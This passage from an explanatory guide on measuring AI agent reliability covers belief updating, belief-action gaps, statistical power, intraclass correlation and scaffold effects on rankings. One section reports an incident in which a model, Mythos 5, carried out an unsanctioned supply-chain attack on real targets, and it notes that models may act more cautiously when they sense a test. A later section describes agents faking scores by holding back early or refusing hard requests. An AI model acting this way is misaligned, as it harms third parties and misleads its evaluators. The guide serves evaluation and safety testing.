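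For example, suppose one colleague succeeds 70% of the time and another 50%. An agent tries each once, keeps whichever succeeded and picks at random after a tie. It settles on the worse colleague in 40% of runs: 15% where only that colleague succeeded (0.3 × 0.5) and 25% after a tie (0.5 × 0.5). Averaged over many runs, it chooses the better colleague about 60% of the time, which could look like continued exploration, but the separate runs show that it never explores after the second round.

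*Failing to Explore* (2026) found the same weakness in other interactive tasks. The language models did worse on every task than simple strategies that explore first and then use the best option found, however many attempts they had. In a search for the highest point on a hidden curve, Qwen2.5-7B often settled near a local peak early and spent most of its remaining attempts there.

More exploration helps only if the agent can use the results. In AdaExploreBench, described earlier, forcing models to probe more did not improve their decisions.

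### Changing a belief too little or too much

Once the agent has an observation, the tester can measure how far its belief moves. The weight of evidence does this using odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀ (odds after / odds before)

The unit is the deciban. A move from 50% to 80% changes the odds from 1 to 4, which is about 6 decibans. A move from 80% to 94% changes them from 4 to about 16, which is also about 6 decibans, although the probability rises by only 14 points. The measure can therefore be used to compare agents that start with different beliefs.

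In a test with known probabilities, the tester can calculate how far each observation should move the agent's belief. In an earlier example, Chloe declines 20% of good proposals for unrelated reasons, and a change in her hidden rule raises this to 60%. A refusal is three times as likely if the rule has changed, so it should raise the agent's belief in a change by 4.8 decibans. An acceptance is half as likely, so it should lower that belief by 3.0 decibans. An agent that starts with a 10% belief in a change should reach 50% after two refusals. If it reports 15% instead, it has updated too little, and 95% would be too much.

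*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) applied the measure to 96,000 biological hypotheses, most of them for training. For example, one kind of hypothesis was that a certain drug increases the activity of a certain gene in a type of cancer cell. The model received up to 16 results from related experiments and gave a probability that the hypothesis was true. To study how the probability changed with evidence, the researchers asked for it before any results and after each new one, for 768 hypotheses.

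Real evidence has no known weight, so Igoe and colleagues compared the size of the updates with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. They summarise the comparison as a slope, which is 1 if the updates were the right size on average and 0.5 if they were twice as large as the outcomes justified.

Every model had a slope below 1, so all of them overreacted. Qwen3 without reasoning had a slope of 0.13. When it moved from 50% to 91% (10 decibans), the outcomes justified a move to only about 57% (1.3 decibans). A version the researchers trained to state accurate probabilities had a slope of 0.89. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had slopes between these two.

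The slopes exaggerate most models' overreaction because each stated probability was a single random sample. Some apparent updates were therefore noise, which is unrelated to the truth and pulls the slope towards 0. Noise isn't the whole explanation, since another trained version, which had no randomness, still had a slope of 0.41. Testers measuring an agent's updates should ask for each probability several times and average the answers.

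The slope also leaves out every case in which the stated probability didn't change. For the model that reached 0.89, these cases made up 68% of all updates. Much of the evidence was inconclusive, so making no change was often right. But a model that ignored most of the important evidence and reacted sensibly to the rest could also get a good slope. Measuring how often beliefs stay unchanged after clearly relevant evidence would reveal this.

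Igoe and colleagues also checked whether the models were consistent. The final belief should not depend on the order of the evidence, and a supporting result and a refuting result together should have the same effect as the sum of their separate effects. The joint effect differed from that sum by 7.5 decibans for Qwen3 without reasoning, and by less than 1 deciban for both versions trained by reinforcement learning. A tester can run the same check on an agent by presenting several observations in different orders.

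A model that weighs evidence well may still choose poorly which evidence to seek. When asked directly which experiment to see first, models chose results that reduced uncertainty by at most 0.062 bits on average, compared with 0.023 for a random choice. The model with the slope of 0.89 did no better than the others. A separate program used another trained model's probabilities to calculate which experiment would be most informative, and its choices reduced uncertainty by 0.155 bits.

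### Acting against a belief

An agent can also reach a sensible belief and then act as if it hadn't. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measure this as

belief-action gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the chosen action

where both expected values use the agent's own belief. Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that Ben can make only Thursday, and a correct booking is worth 1. Booking Thursday has an expected value of 0.8 and booking Tuesday 0.2. If the agent books Tuesday, the gap is 0.6. Even the best choice falls 0.2 short of what the agent could expect if it knew which day suited Ben. That remaining loss comes from uncertainty, so the remedy is to ask Ben. The remedy for the gap is to make the agent act on what it already believes.

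Okcu and colleagues studied gpt-oss-20b in a small grid world, where the agent has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 trajectories. They trained classifiers on the model's internal activity to estimate the agent's beliefs about its position and whether it had the key, and they used its choices to estimate how much it valued each position. The average gap was 0.467 when they forced the model to act at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned.

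The fall suggests that reasoning helps the model act on what it knows, but both estimates have weaknesses. Before reasoning, the estimated values predicted which of four directions the agent chose in only 29% of new situations, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of the larger gap before reasoning may therefore reflect a poor estimate of what the agent valued. After reasoning, the classifiers located the agent exactly in only 13% of new situations, down from 35%.

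Other evidence from the study doesn't depend on these estimates. In three closely examined cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into the wall. The researchers also tracked which action the model preferred at each point in its reasoning and repeatedly asked it to describe its surroundings. The preferred action changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes coincided with any description changing from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Most changes in the preferred action therefore did not come from correcting a mistake about the surroundings.

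The reasoning the model had already written strongly affected its choice of action. When the researchers combined one situation with the reasoning from another, the model assigned 60–67% probability to the action that fit the borrowed reasoning and 13–17% to the action it had originally chosen in the actual situation. This supports the advice to let the agent reason afresh after each swap.

A tester who can't see the model's internal activity can still look for a gap by asking the agent what it believes. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) did this in *Instrumenting Failure* with three models of 12 to 14 billion parameters. The models played five games with hidden information, including poker and Liar's Dice. At each decision, the model chose an action and then, in a separate request that didn't mention its choice, gave probabilities for what the opponent was hiding.

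At temperature 0, actions suited stated beliefs more often than chance by 19 percentage points for Qwen and 17 for Mistral, but 4 points less often than chance for OLMo. These comparisons cover only situations in which the action responded to the state of the game. The request for a belief and the request for an action described the opponent differently, so the model may have formed a different belief for each. The conflict between the two answers therefore doesn't establish that the model ignored what it believed.

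Kingston and colleagues also checked whether the models' actions depended on the state of the game. They compared the models with a nearly unbeatable strategy calculated by computer. In 38 combinations of model, game and opponent, this strategy's action depended on the state of the game, but in 10 of those the language model's action never did. An agent that always makes the same move may sometimes match its stated belief by chance, so this check should come before any measure of the gap between stated beliefs and actions.

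The temperature affects this check. Across a wider set of 46 combinations, the number in which the action never varied with the state fell from 16 at temperature 0 to 5 at temperature 0.2. Some of that fall may be due to extra randomness, and only repeated sampling from each state can distinguish this from a real response to the state. But temperature 0 can also hide a real response, because an agent at that setting always chooses the most likely action, even if an observation has lowered that action's probability from 95% to 55%.

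### Replaying a safety incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced models could do if misused, giving them access to the open internet and disabling some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026, during a routine test of hacking ability. Some agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), AISI examined why one model, Mythos 5, pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, an attack through software that other people rely on.

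Such an attack may happen because the model fails to identify its target as real. The tester can check this with a swap test, which replays the scenario many times with and without a message that the target is a real, unrelated person, and compares the attack rates. The message may make no difference, even though the model's answers often describe attacking as harmful when the tester asks about it separately.

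This result would be evidence against the idea that a clearer warning could prevent the attack. It could look like a gap between the model's beliefs and its actions, but the model might not believe the message, since tests often use invented scenarios. The separate question might also prompt a judgement that the model never made during the task.

To help decide between these explanations, the tester could copy the run just before the attack and ask the copy how likely it is that the target is a real person. A low estimate would suggest that the agent's belief is wrong, which more convincing evidence might correct. If the estimate is high and the agent attacks anyway, that would suggest it fails to act on what it believes. More information would then be unlikely to help, and the operator would need to retrain the model or remove its ability to carry out the attack.

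Another model might attack less often in the same replays because clues that it is being tested make it more cautious than it would be in real use. A lower attack rate therefore wouldn't necessarily mean that the model is safer. To check for this, the tester could vary those clues while keeping the target and the task the same.

A result of "no difference" is also weak evidence if it comes from only a few replays. Suppose a model attacks in 60% of replays without the warning, and the tester runs 20 replays with the warning and 20 without. The margin of error on the difference is about 30 percentage points, so a warning that cut the attack rate to 40% could easily appear to have no effect.

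## Comparing models and choosing the number of runs

How many runs a comparison needs depends on how much the results vary and on what the tester wants to claim.

### Runs, tasks and scaffolds

Suppose agent A succeeds in 64% of its runs on 100 tasks and agent B in 60%. A's lead may come from lucky runs, from tasks that happen to suit it, or from a scaffold that suits its model. Repeating the same tasks in the same scaffold reduces only the effect of lucky runs.

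| Claim | What the tester must vary |
|---|---|
| A beats B on these 100 tasks | Runs |
| A beats B on similar tasks | Runs and tasks |
| A's model is better than B's | Runs, tasks and scaffolds |

The margin of error can differ greatly between these claims. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4o with web search 64 times on each of GAIA's 53 easiest questions. It answered 22.7% correctly. The margin of error is 8.7 percentage points for questions of this kind, but the paper's figures imply only about 0.9 points for those 53 questions alone. The paper also gives a simpler formula that treats all 3,392 answers as independent. That formula would give 1.4 points, which is wrong for both claims.

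Some benchmarks publish only the smaller margin of error, which is based on reruns alone. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives Terminal-Bench 2.0 as an example and advises readers to treat such margins as lower bounds.

If the tester can afford a fixed number of runs, more tasks usually help more than more runs per task:

variance of the average score = variance between tasks / number of tasks + variance between runs / total number of runs

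Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs in total, where results vary five times as much between tasks as between runs of the same task. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. Testing consistency still requires several runs per task.

Both agents should attempt the same tasks, so that the tester can compare them task by task. Suppose each agent's success rate has a standard deviation of 40 points across 100 tasks, and the two agents' rates have a correlation of 0.9. The standard error of the difference between their average success rates is 5.7 points if they attempt separate sets of tasks and 1.8 points if they attempt the same set. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this pairing because the same questions tend to be hard for similar models.

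### How many runs detect a difference

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. For two agents on a fixed benchmark, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate

runs per agent = 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ]²

where σ is the standard deviation of single-run scores and Δ is the difference to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. If σ is 1.5 points and Δ is 2 points, the result is 8.8, so each agent needs about nine runs of the whole benchmark. The table covers the lowest, middle and highest standard deviations in their study of coding agents.

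| Difference to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

The formula applies when the tester already knows σ. A tester who has to estimate σ from the same runs needs about ten runs instead of nine, and cannot estimate it from a single run.

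These numbers apply to a benchmark of 500 tasks. With 50 similar tasks, σ would be about 4.7 points, and detecting a 2-point difference would take almost 90 runs per agent.

The result from nine runs also applies only to those 500 tasks. Suppose the gap between the agents' success rates varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points. Even with unlimited runs, using the average gap on these 500 tasks to estimate the gap on similar tasks would leave a standard error of 1.3 points. The test would then have 80% power only for differences of about 3.8 points or more.

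Small benchmarks with one run per task can detect only large differences between agents. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) uses McNemar's test, which considers only the tasks that one agent solved and the other didn't. If all m of these tasks favour the same agent, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance is 2 × 0.5^m, which first falls below 5% when m is 6. On 48 SWE-bench tasks, the smallest gap that can be statistically significant is therefore 12.5 points. In practice, each agent solves some tasks that the other doesn't, and the true gap must be 20.7 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. On the 33 tasks of AssistantBench, a significant result requires a gap of at least 18.2 points, but the best and worst agents differed by only 15.2, so no two agents differed significantly.

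Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated that their flight-delay task would need about 20 runs of each pairing of model and scaffold to detect the widest gap between any two pairings, and about 66 to detect the widest gap between two scaffolds with the same model. They chose these gaps after seeing the results, so the observed gaps probably overstate the true differences. For a new test, they advise choosing the number of runs in advance, based on the smallest difference that would change a decision.

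### When nothing goes wrong

If a serious error never occurs in n independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 30 runs without the error, the limit is about 10%, since an agent that makes the error 9.5% of the time would complete 30 clean runs one time in 20. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 clean runs, and 0.1% takes 3,000.

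Likewise, an agent that solves a task in all 20 runs could still fail it up to 14% of the time.

The limit applies only to conditions like those in the test. Thirty runs of the meeting task without an error provide little evidence about an agent that handles refunds. If agent B makes one error in 30 runs and agent A makes none, this doesn't show that A is safer, because a single error would create the same gap between two equally reliable agents.

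### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC), introduced earlier for tasks, is the share of the variance in single-run results that comes from real differences between the things under comparison. It also shows how much averaging helps, because the average of n runs has the reliability

reliability = n × ICC / [1 + (n − 1) × ICC]

A reliability of 0.8 means that 80% of the variation in the averages is real and 20% is noise from the runs. With an ICC of 0.304, the reliability is 0.30 for one run, 0.69 for five and 0.81 for ten.

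Mustahsan and colleagues measured the figure of 0.304 for GPT-4o on GAIA's 26 hardest questions. It is based on differences between questions, so it implies that an average of ten runs would distinguish fairly well between questions that are easier and harder for GPT-4o. This reliability doesn't apply to comparing GPT-4o with another model.

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, instead compared configurations of an agent that had to find and operate a published scientific model, for example to estimate the redshift of galaxies from images. They varied the information in the prompt, the use of reasoning, the instruction to check the answer, the time limit and the language model. They ran each of the 432 resulting configurations five times on four tasks. In 42% of cases, a configuration finished the task in some runs but not in others.

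*Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) measured how much an agent's research conclusion varied between runs. The agents received simulated monthly investment returns with eight possible predictors, built a forecasting model and stated whether it would beat the historical average. Each agent ran three times on each of 40 datasets. Variation between runs made up 26% of the variance of a single conclusion for Claude Opus 5.5, 41% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 46% for GPT-6.1 Terra. The ICC is 1 minus this share, which gives 0.74, 0.59 and 0.54 respectively.

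| Test | What the ICC compares | ICC | Reliability of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustahsan and colleagues, GPT-4o | 26 hard questions | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues, GPT-5 | The same questions | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Wiedmann and colleagues, all finished runs | Configurations on the same task | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Wiedmann and colleagues, genuine attempts only | Configurations on the same task | 0.46 | 0.81 |
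| Liu, Claude Opus 5.5 | Datasets with equally strong signals | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Liu, GPT-6.1 Terra | Datasets with equally strong signals | 0.54 | 0.85 |

Wiedmann and colleagues conclude that comparing configurations takes about five runs of each. This is suitable when the configurations differ as much as theirs did, where some received a full recipe for the task and others received no help. On a set of astronomy questions, nearly every run relied on the same weak specialist model, so the configurations scored much alike. The intraclass correlation (ICC) among genuine attempts was 0.07, and a reliability of 0.8 would have taken 54 runs of each configuration. Comparing two similar models may also take far more than five runs of each, and a power calculation would give the number.

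An agent can have a higher ICC than another and still be less consistent from run to run. Mustahsan and colleagues infer that GPT-5 is more consistent than GPT-4o because its ICC on the hard questions was 0.63, compared with 0.30 for GPT-4o. But their figures imply that two runs of GPT-5 disagreed on about 19% of these questions, and two runs of GPT-4o on only about 9%. GPT-4o answered just 6.6% of the questions correctly, so most of its runs agreed because they failed. GPT-5's ICC was higher because its success rate varied much more from question to question.

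They also argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC improves too. On 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts, GPT-5 scored 77% with an ICC of 0.50, and GPT-4o with search scored 64% with an ICC of 0.74. For those 50 questions, with 64 runs each, the margin of error on the 13-point difference is only about 1.4 points. The gain on those questions is therefore well established, even though GPT-5's answers varied more.

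Estimates of the ICC from a few runs can be too high. For GPT-4o on the hard questions, the estimate fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64. Most of this fall comes from the formula, which uses the variance of the question averages as the variance between questions, although those averages also contain noise from the runs. Subtracting the variance between runs, divided by the number of runs per question, corrects this.

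A reliable average can also be wrong. When the data contained no predictor, Claude Opus 5.5 still predicted that it would beat the historical average in 34% of Liu's 110 datasets, while a standard statistical test gave a false positive in 8%. The prompt also adds uncertainty that repeating it can't reveal. In a related experiment, Opus gave a positive conclusion in 61% of cases when told that earlier research pointed to a real signal, and in 32% when told that success was very unlikely.

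### The scaffold can change the ranking

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) used 29,923 runs on nine agent benchmarks to calculate the reliability of rankings. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models, depending on the benchmark. A buyer choosing between finished products can therefore trust these rankings more than a developer choosing a model for a new scaffold.

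In simplified notation, their formula for ranking models is

reliability = M / [M + MT/t + MS/s + E/(t × s)]

where M is the variance between models, MT and MS are how much a model's advantage varies with the task and with the scaffold, E is the remaining variation, t is the number of tasks and s is the number of scaffolds. Suppose M and MS are 1, MT is 2 and E is 3. With 100 tasks in one scaffold, the reliability is 0.49, and even unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.50. Running 25 tasks in each of four scaffolds takes the same number of runs and gives 0.74.

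In the real data, unlimited extra tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise the projected reliability more, from 0.44 to 0.75. These estimates are imprecise because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds.

Other studies show how much the scaffold can affect comparisons between models. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in one standard scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that moving Claude Opus 4.5 from that scaffold to Claude Code changed its score by 9.5 points, about twice the range between the six models. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which covers 66 configurations, Claude beat GPT on Terminal-Bench in the OpenHands scaffold but lost to it in three others.

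*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) provides weaker evidence. It reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on τ-bench by up to 27 points, but each score came from one run of 15 tasks. The largest change was therefore four tasks, and noise between single runs was about two tasks.

There is also evidence that rankings can stay the same when the scaffold changes. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which agents' scores were hard to predict in a new scaffold but their order remained stable. Averaging across benchmarks may explain part of the disagreement. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the scaffold can reverse the order of models within one benchmark, but that opposite effects on different benchmarks can cancel in an overall average. With the Codex scaffold, for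 example, Kimi did worse than the baseline on a set of software tasks but better than the baseline on LOCA-Bench.

A tester can separate these effects by running every model in every scaffold several times. *MedicalHarness* (2026) uses the formula

score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + variation between runs

The interaction is the part that can change a ranking, because it measures how much better a scaffold suits one model than another. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 led DeepSWE-preview by 32.1 points in one scaffold and by 0.5 in the other. Its lead averaged 16.3 points, but the choice of scaffold moved it by 15.8 points in either direction.

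### Comparing adaptability fairly

Both models should use the same scaffold, including the same memory system, and the same environment seeds. A further test in each developer's own scaffold can show how the finished products would perform for users.

The models also need the same budget of tokens, money or time. Comparing them at only one budget may not be enough, because models benefit differently from a larger one, so their ranking may change. Wiedmann and colleagues gave agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes. The time limit affected Claude Sonnet 5's scores more than any other setting they varied, but had little effect on the largest Qwen model's scores. For the smallest Qwen model, extra time raised the share of runs that finished but lowered the average score of those runs, partly because weaker runs now finished.

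The report should give each model's starting score beside its improvement, so that readers can allow for ceiling effects. To find the margin of error on the difference in improvement, the tester can use the bootstrap:

1. Draw tasks at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test. Use the same draw for both models.
2. For each task drawn, draw whole trials with replacement, separately for each model. The episodes of a trial must stay together because each depends on the ones before it.
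3. Recalculate both models' improvement and the difference between them.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Resampling both tasks and trials tends to make the range too wide, which is safer than making it too narrow. For a claim about these tasks only, the tester should resample just the trials. With three trials per task, this method underestimates the variance by about a third. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites research on the bootstrap's false positives in small samples and on the advantages of Welch's t-test, a standard comparison of two averages.

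Three trials per task are seldom enough to rank models reliably by learning slope. Suppose a test has 20 tasks of five episodes each, and each episode's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 20 points. The slope of a single trial then has a standard deviation of 6.3 points per episode. Averaged over 20 tasks and three trials, the difference in slope between two models has a standard error of about 1.2 points, slightly more than the gap between Qwen 3.8 Max and Claude Opus 5.5 on Learn2Play Bench. If one model's true slope were one point higher, the test would rank the two models in the wrong order 19% of the time and detect the difference only 14% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 32 trials per task.

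*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) gives measured results for a similar problem, in which models revised their own scaffolds for the ARC-AGI-3 games. Across 27 independent series, the change in score had a standard deviation of 11.9 points. With that much variation, detecting an average gain of 10 points with 80% power would take 14 series, a gain of 5 points would take 47, and a gain of 3 points would take 126. If two models had three series each, their gains would have to differ by about 27 points to be told apart. The standard deviation may somewhat overstate the variation for a single model, because the series came from nine different conditions.

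Scoring each version of a scaffold more often may not help much. If most of the variation lies between series, even unlimited repeats would lower the smallest detectable gain only from about 6.4 points to 5.9. To detect smaller gains, the tester would need more independent series.

### One score or two

Someone choosing an agent may want a single score that combines consistency and adaptability. A formula fixed in advance is easy to apply to many agents, and it stops a company from advertising only the measure its agent does well on.

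The ranking of two agents can depend more on the formula used to combine their scores than on the agents themselves. Suppose agent A scores 0.9 for consistency and 0.4 for adaptability, while agent B scores 0.5 and 0.8. With equal weights, both average 0.65. Giving consistency 60% of the weight puts A ahead by 0.70 to 0.62, and giving adaptability 60% puts B ahead by 0.68 to 0.60. Multiplying the two scores and taking the square root also puts B ahead, by 0.63 to 0.60. Each combined score hides that A copes badly with change and B is hard to predict.

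Scoring stability and the use of new information separately, with a minimum for each, seems better than combining them, because the right balance depends on the job. An organisation that needs one number should choose the weights before testing and show how other weights would change the ranking.

A stable strategy and the use of new information are both easy to fake. An agent can look consistent by returning stored answers, refusing difficult requests or always giving the same conclusion. After Liu told GPT-6.1 Sol to apply a 5% significance level, its rate of positive conclusions on datasets with a real signal fell from 59% to 6%. An agent that gave positive conclusions at random 6% of the time would reach the same conclusion in 89% of pairs of runs. A tester can expose such agents by checking their success rate on cases that call for different answers.

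An agent can look adaptable by holding back at the start. An agent that scores 20, 20, 60, 60 and 60 gains 40 points, while one that scores 60 every time gains nothing. Their average scores, 44 and 60, show that the second agent did better overall. A tester can also compare the first episode of each series with separate runs of the same tasks. An agent that does much worse at the start of a series may be holding back, or it may be exploring to do better later.

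Testers can raise any score by choosing which runs to publish. If single-run scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten runs will be about 2.3 points above the average. In *SaaS-Bench*, taking the best of three attempts at each task raised the scores of four models by about 8 points. Testers can prevent this by announcing the number of runs in advance and publishing every run.

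### A model report for two agents

Mustahsan and colleagues propose a card for each test that lists the benchmark, the agent's settings, the number of runs, the scoring rules, the results with their margins of error, and the known limitations. The table below adds strategy, learning and response to change.

Both agents are invented. Agent A always solves 60 of 100 office tasks, never solves 20, and solves the other 20 in five runs out of ten. Agent B always solves 40, never solves 10, and solves the other 50 in six runs out of ten. Both average 70% in the main scaffold.

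Agent A suits unattended work that rarely changes, provided its users avoid the tasks it always fails. Agent B suits changing work in which someone checks the results. B also did better in the second scaffold, so the two agents may not tie elsewhere. B made one serious error, which is too little evidence to conclude that it is less safe than A.

| Item | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Model and scaffold | Model A, dated version; office scaffold 2.3 | Model B, dated version; office scaffold 2.3 |
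| Settings | Temperature 1.0, 60 steps, $0.50 limit | The same |
| Main test | 100 tasks, 10 graded runs each | The same |
| Runs replaced after provider faults | 12 | 9 |
| Average success rate | 70% | 70% |
| Margin of error, these tasks | ±1.5 points | ±2.3 points |
| Margin of error, similar tasks | ±8 points | ±6 points |
| Tasks solved in no runs, some runs, all runs | 20, 20, 60 | 10, 50, 40 |
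| pass^3 and pass@3 | 62% and 78% | 48% and 88% |
| Outcome consistency, corrected | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| ICC between tasks | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Chance that two runs of a task share a strategy | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Serious errors in 30 safety runs | 0 (rate could be up to 10%) | 1 (rate could be up to 15%) |
| Learning test | 20 tasks, 10 trials of five episodes | The same |
| Average score, first two and last two episodes | 58 and 65 | 46 and 68 |
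| Gain with memory wiped | 1 point | −1 point |
| Gain due to memory | 6 ± 5 points | 23 ± 6 points |
| Recovery score after an unannounced change | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| False alarms when nothing changed | 2% | 12% |
| Share of an observation's benefit obtained | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Average cost per run, and its CV | $0.11, 0.15 | $0.19, 0.48 |
| Success rate in a second scaffold | 61% | 72% |
| Known limits | One prompt; simulated colleagues | The same |
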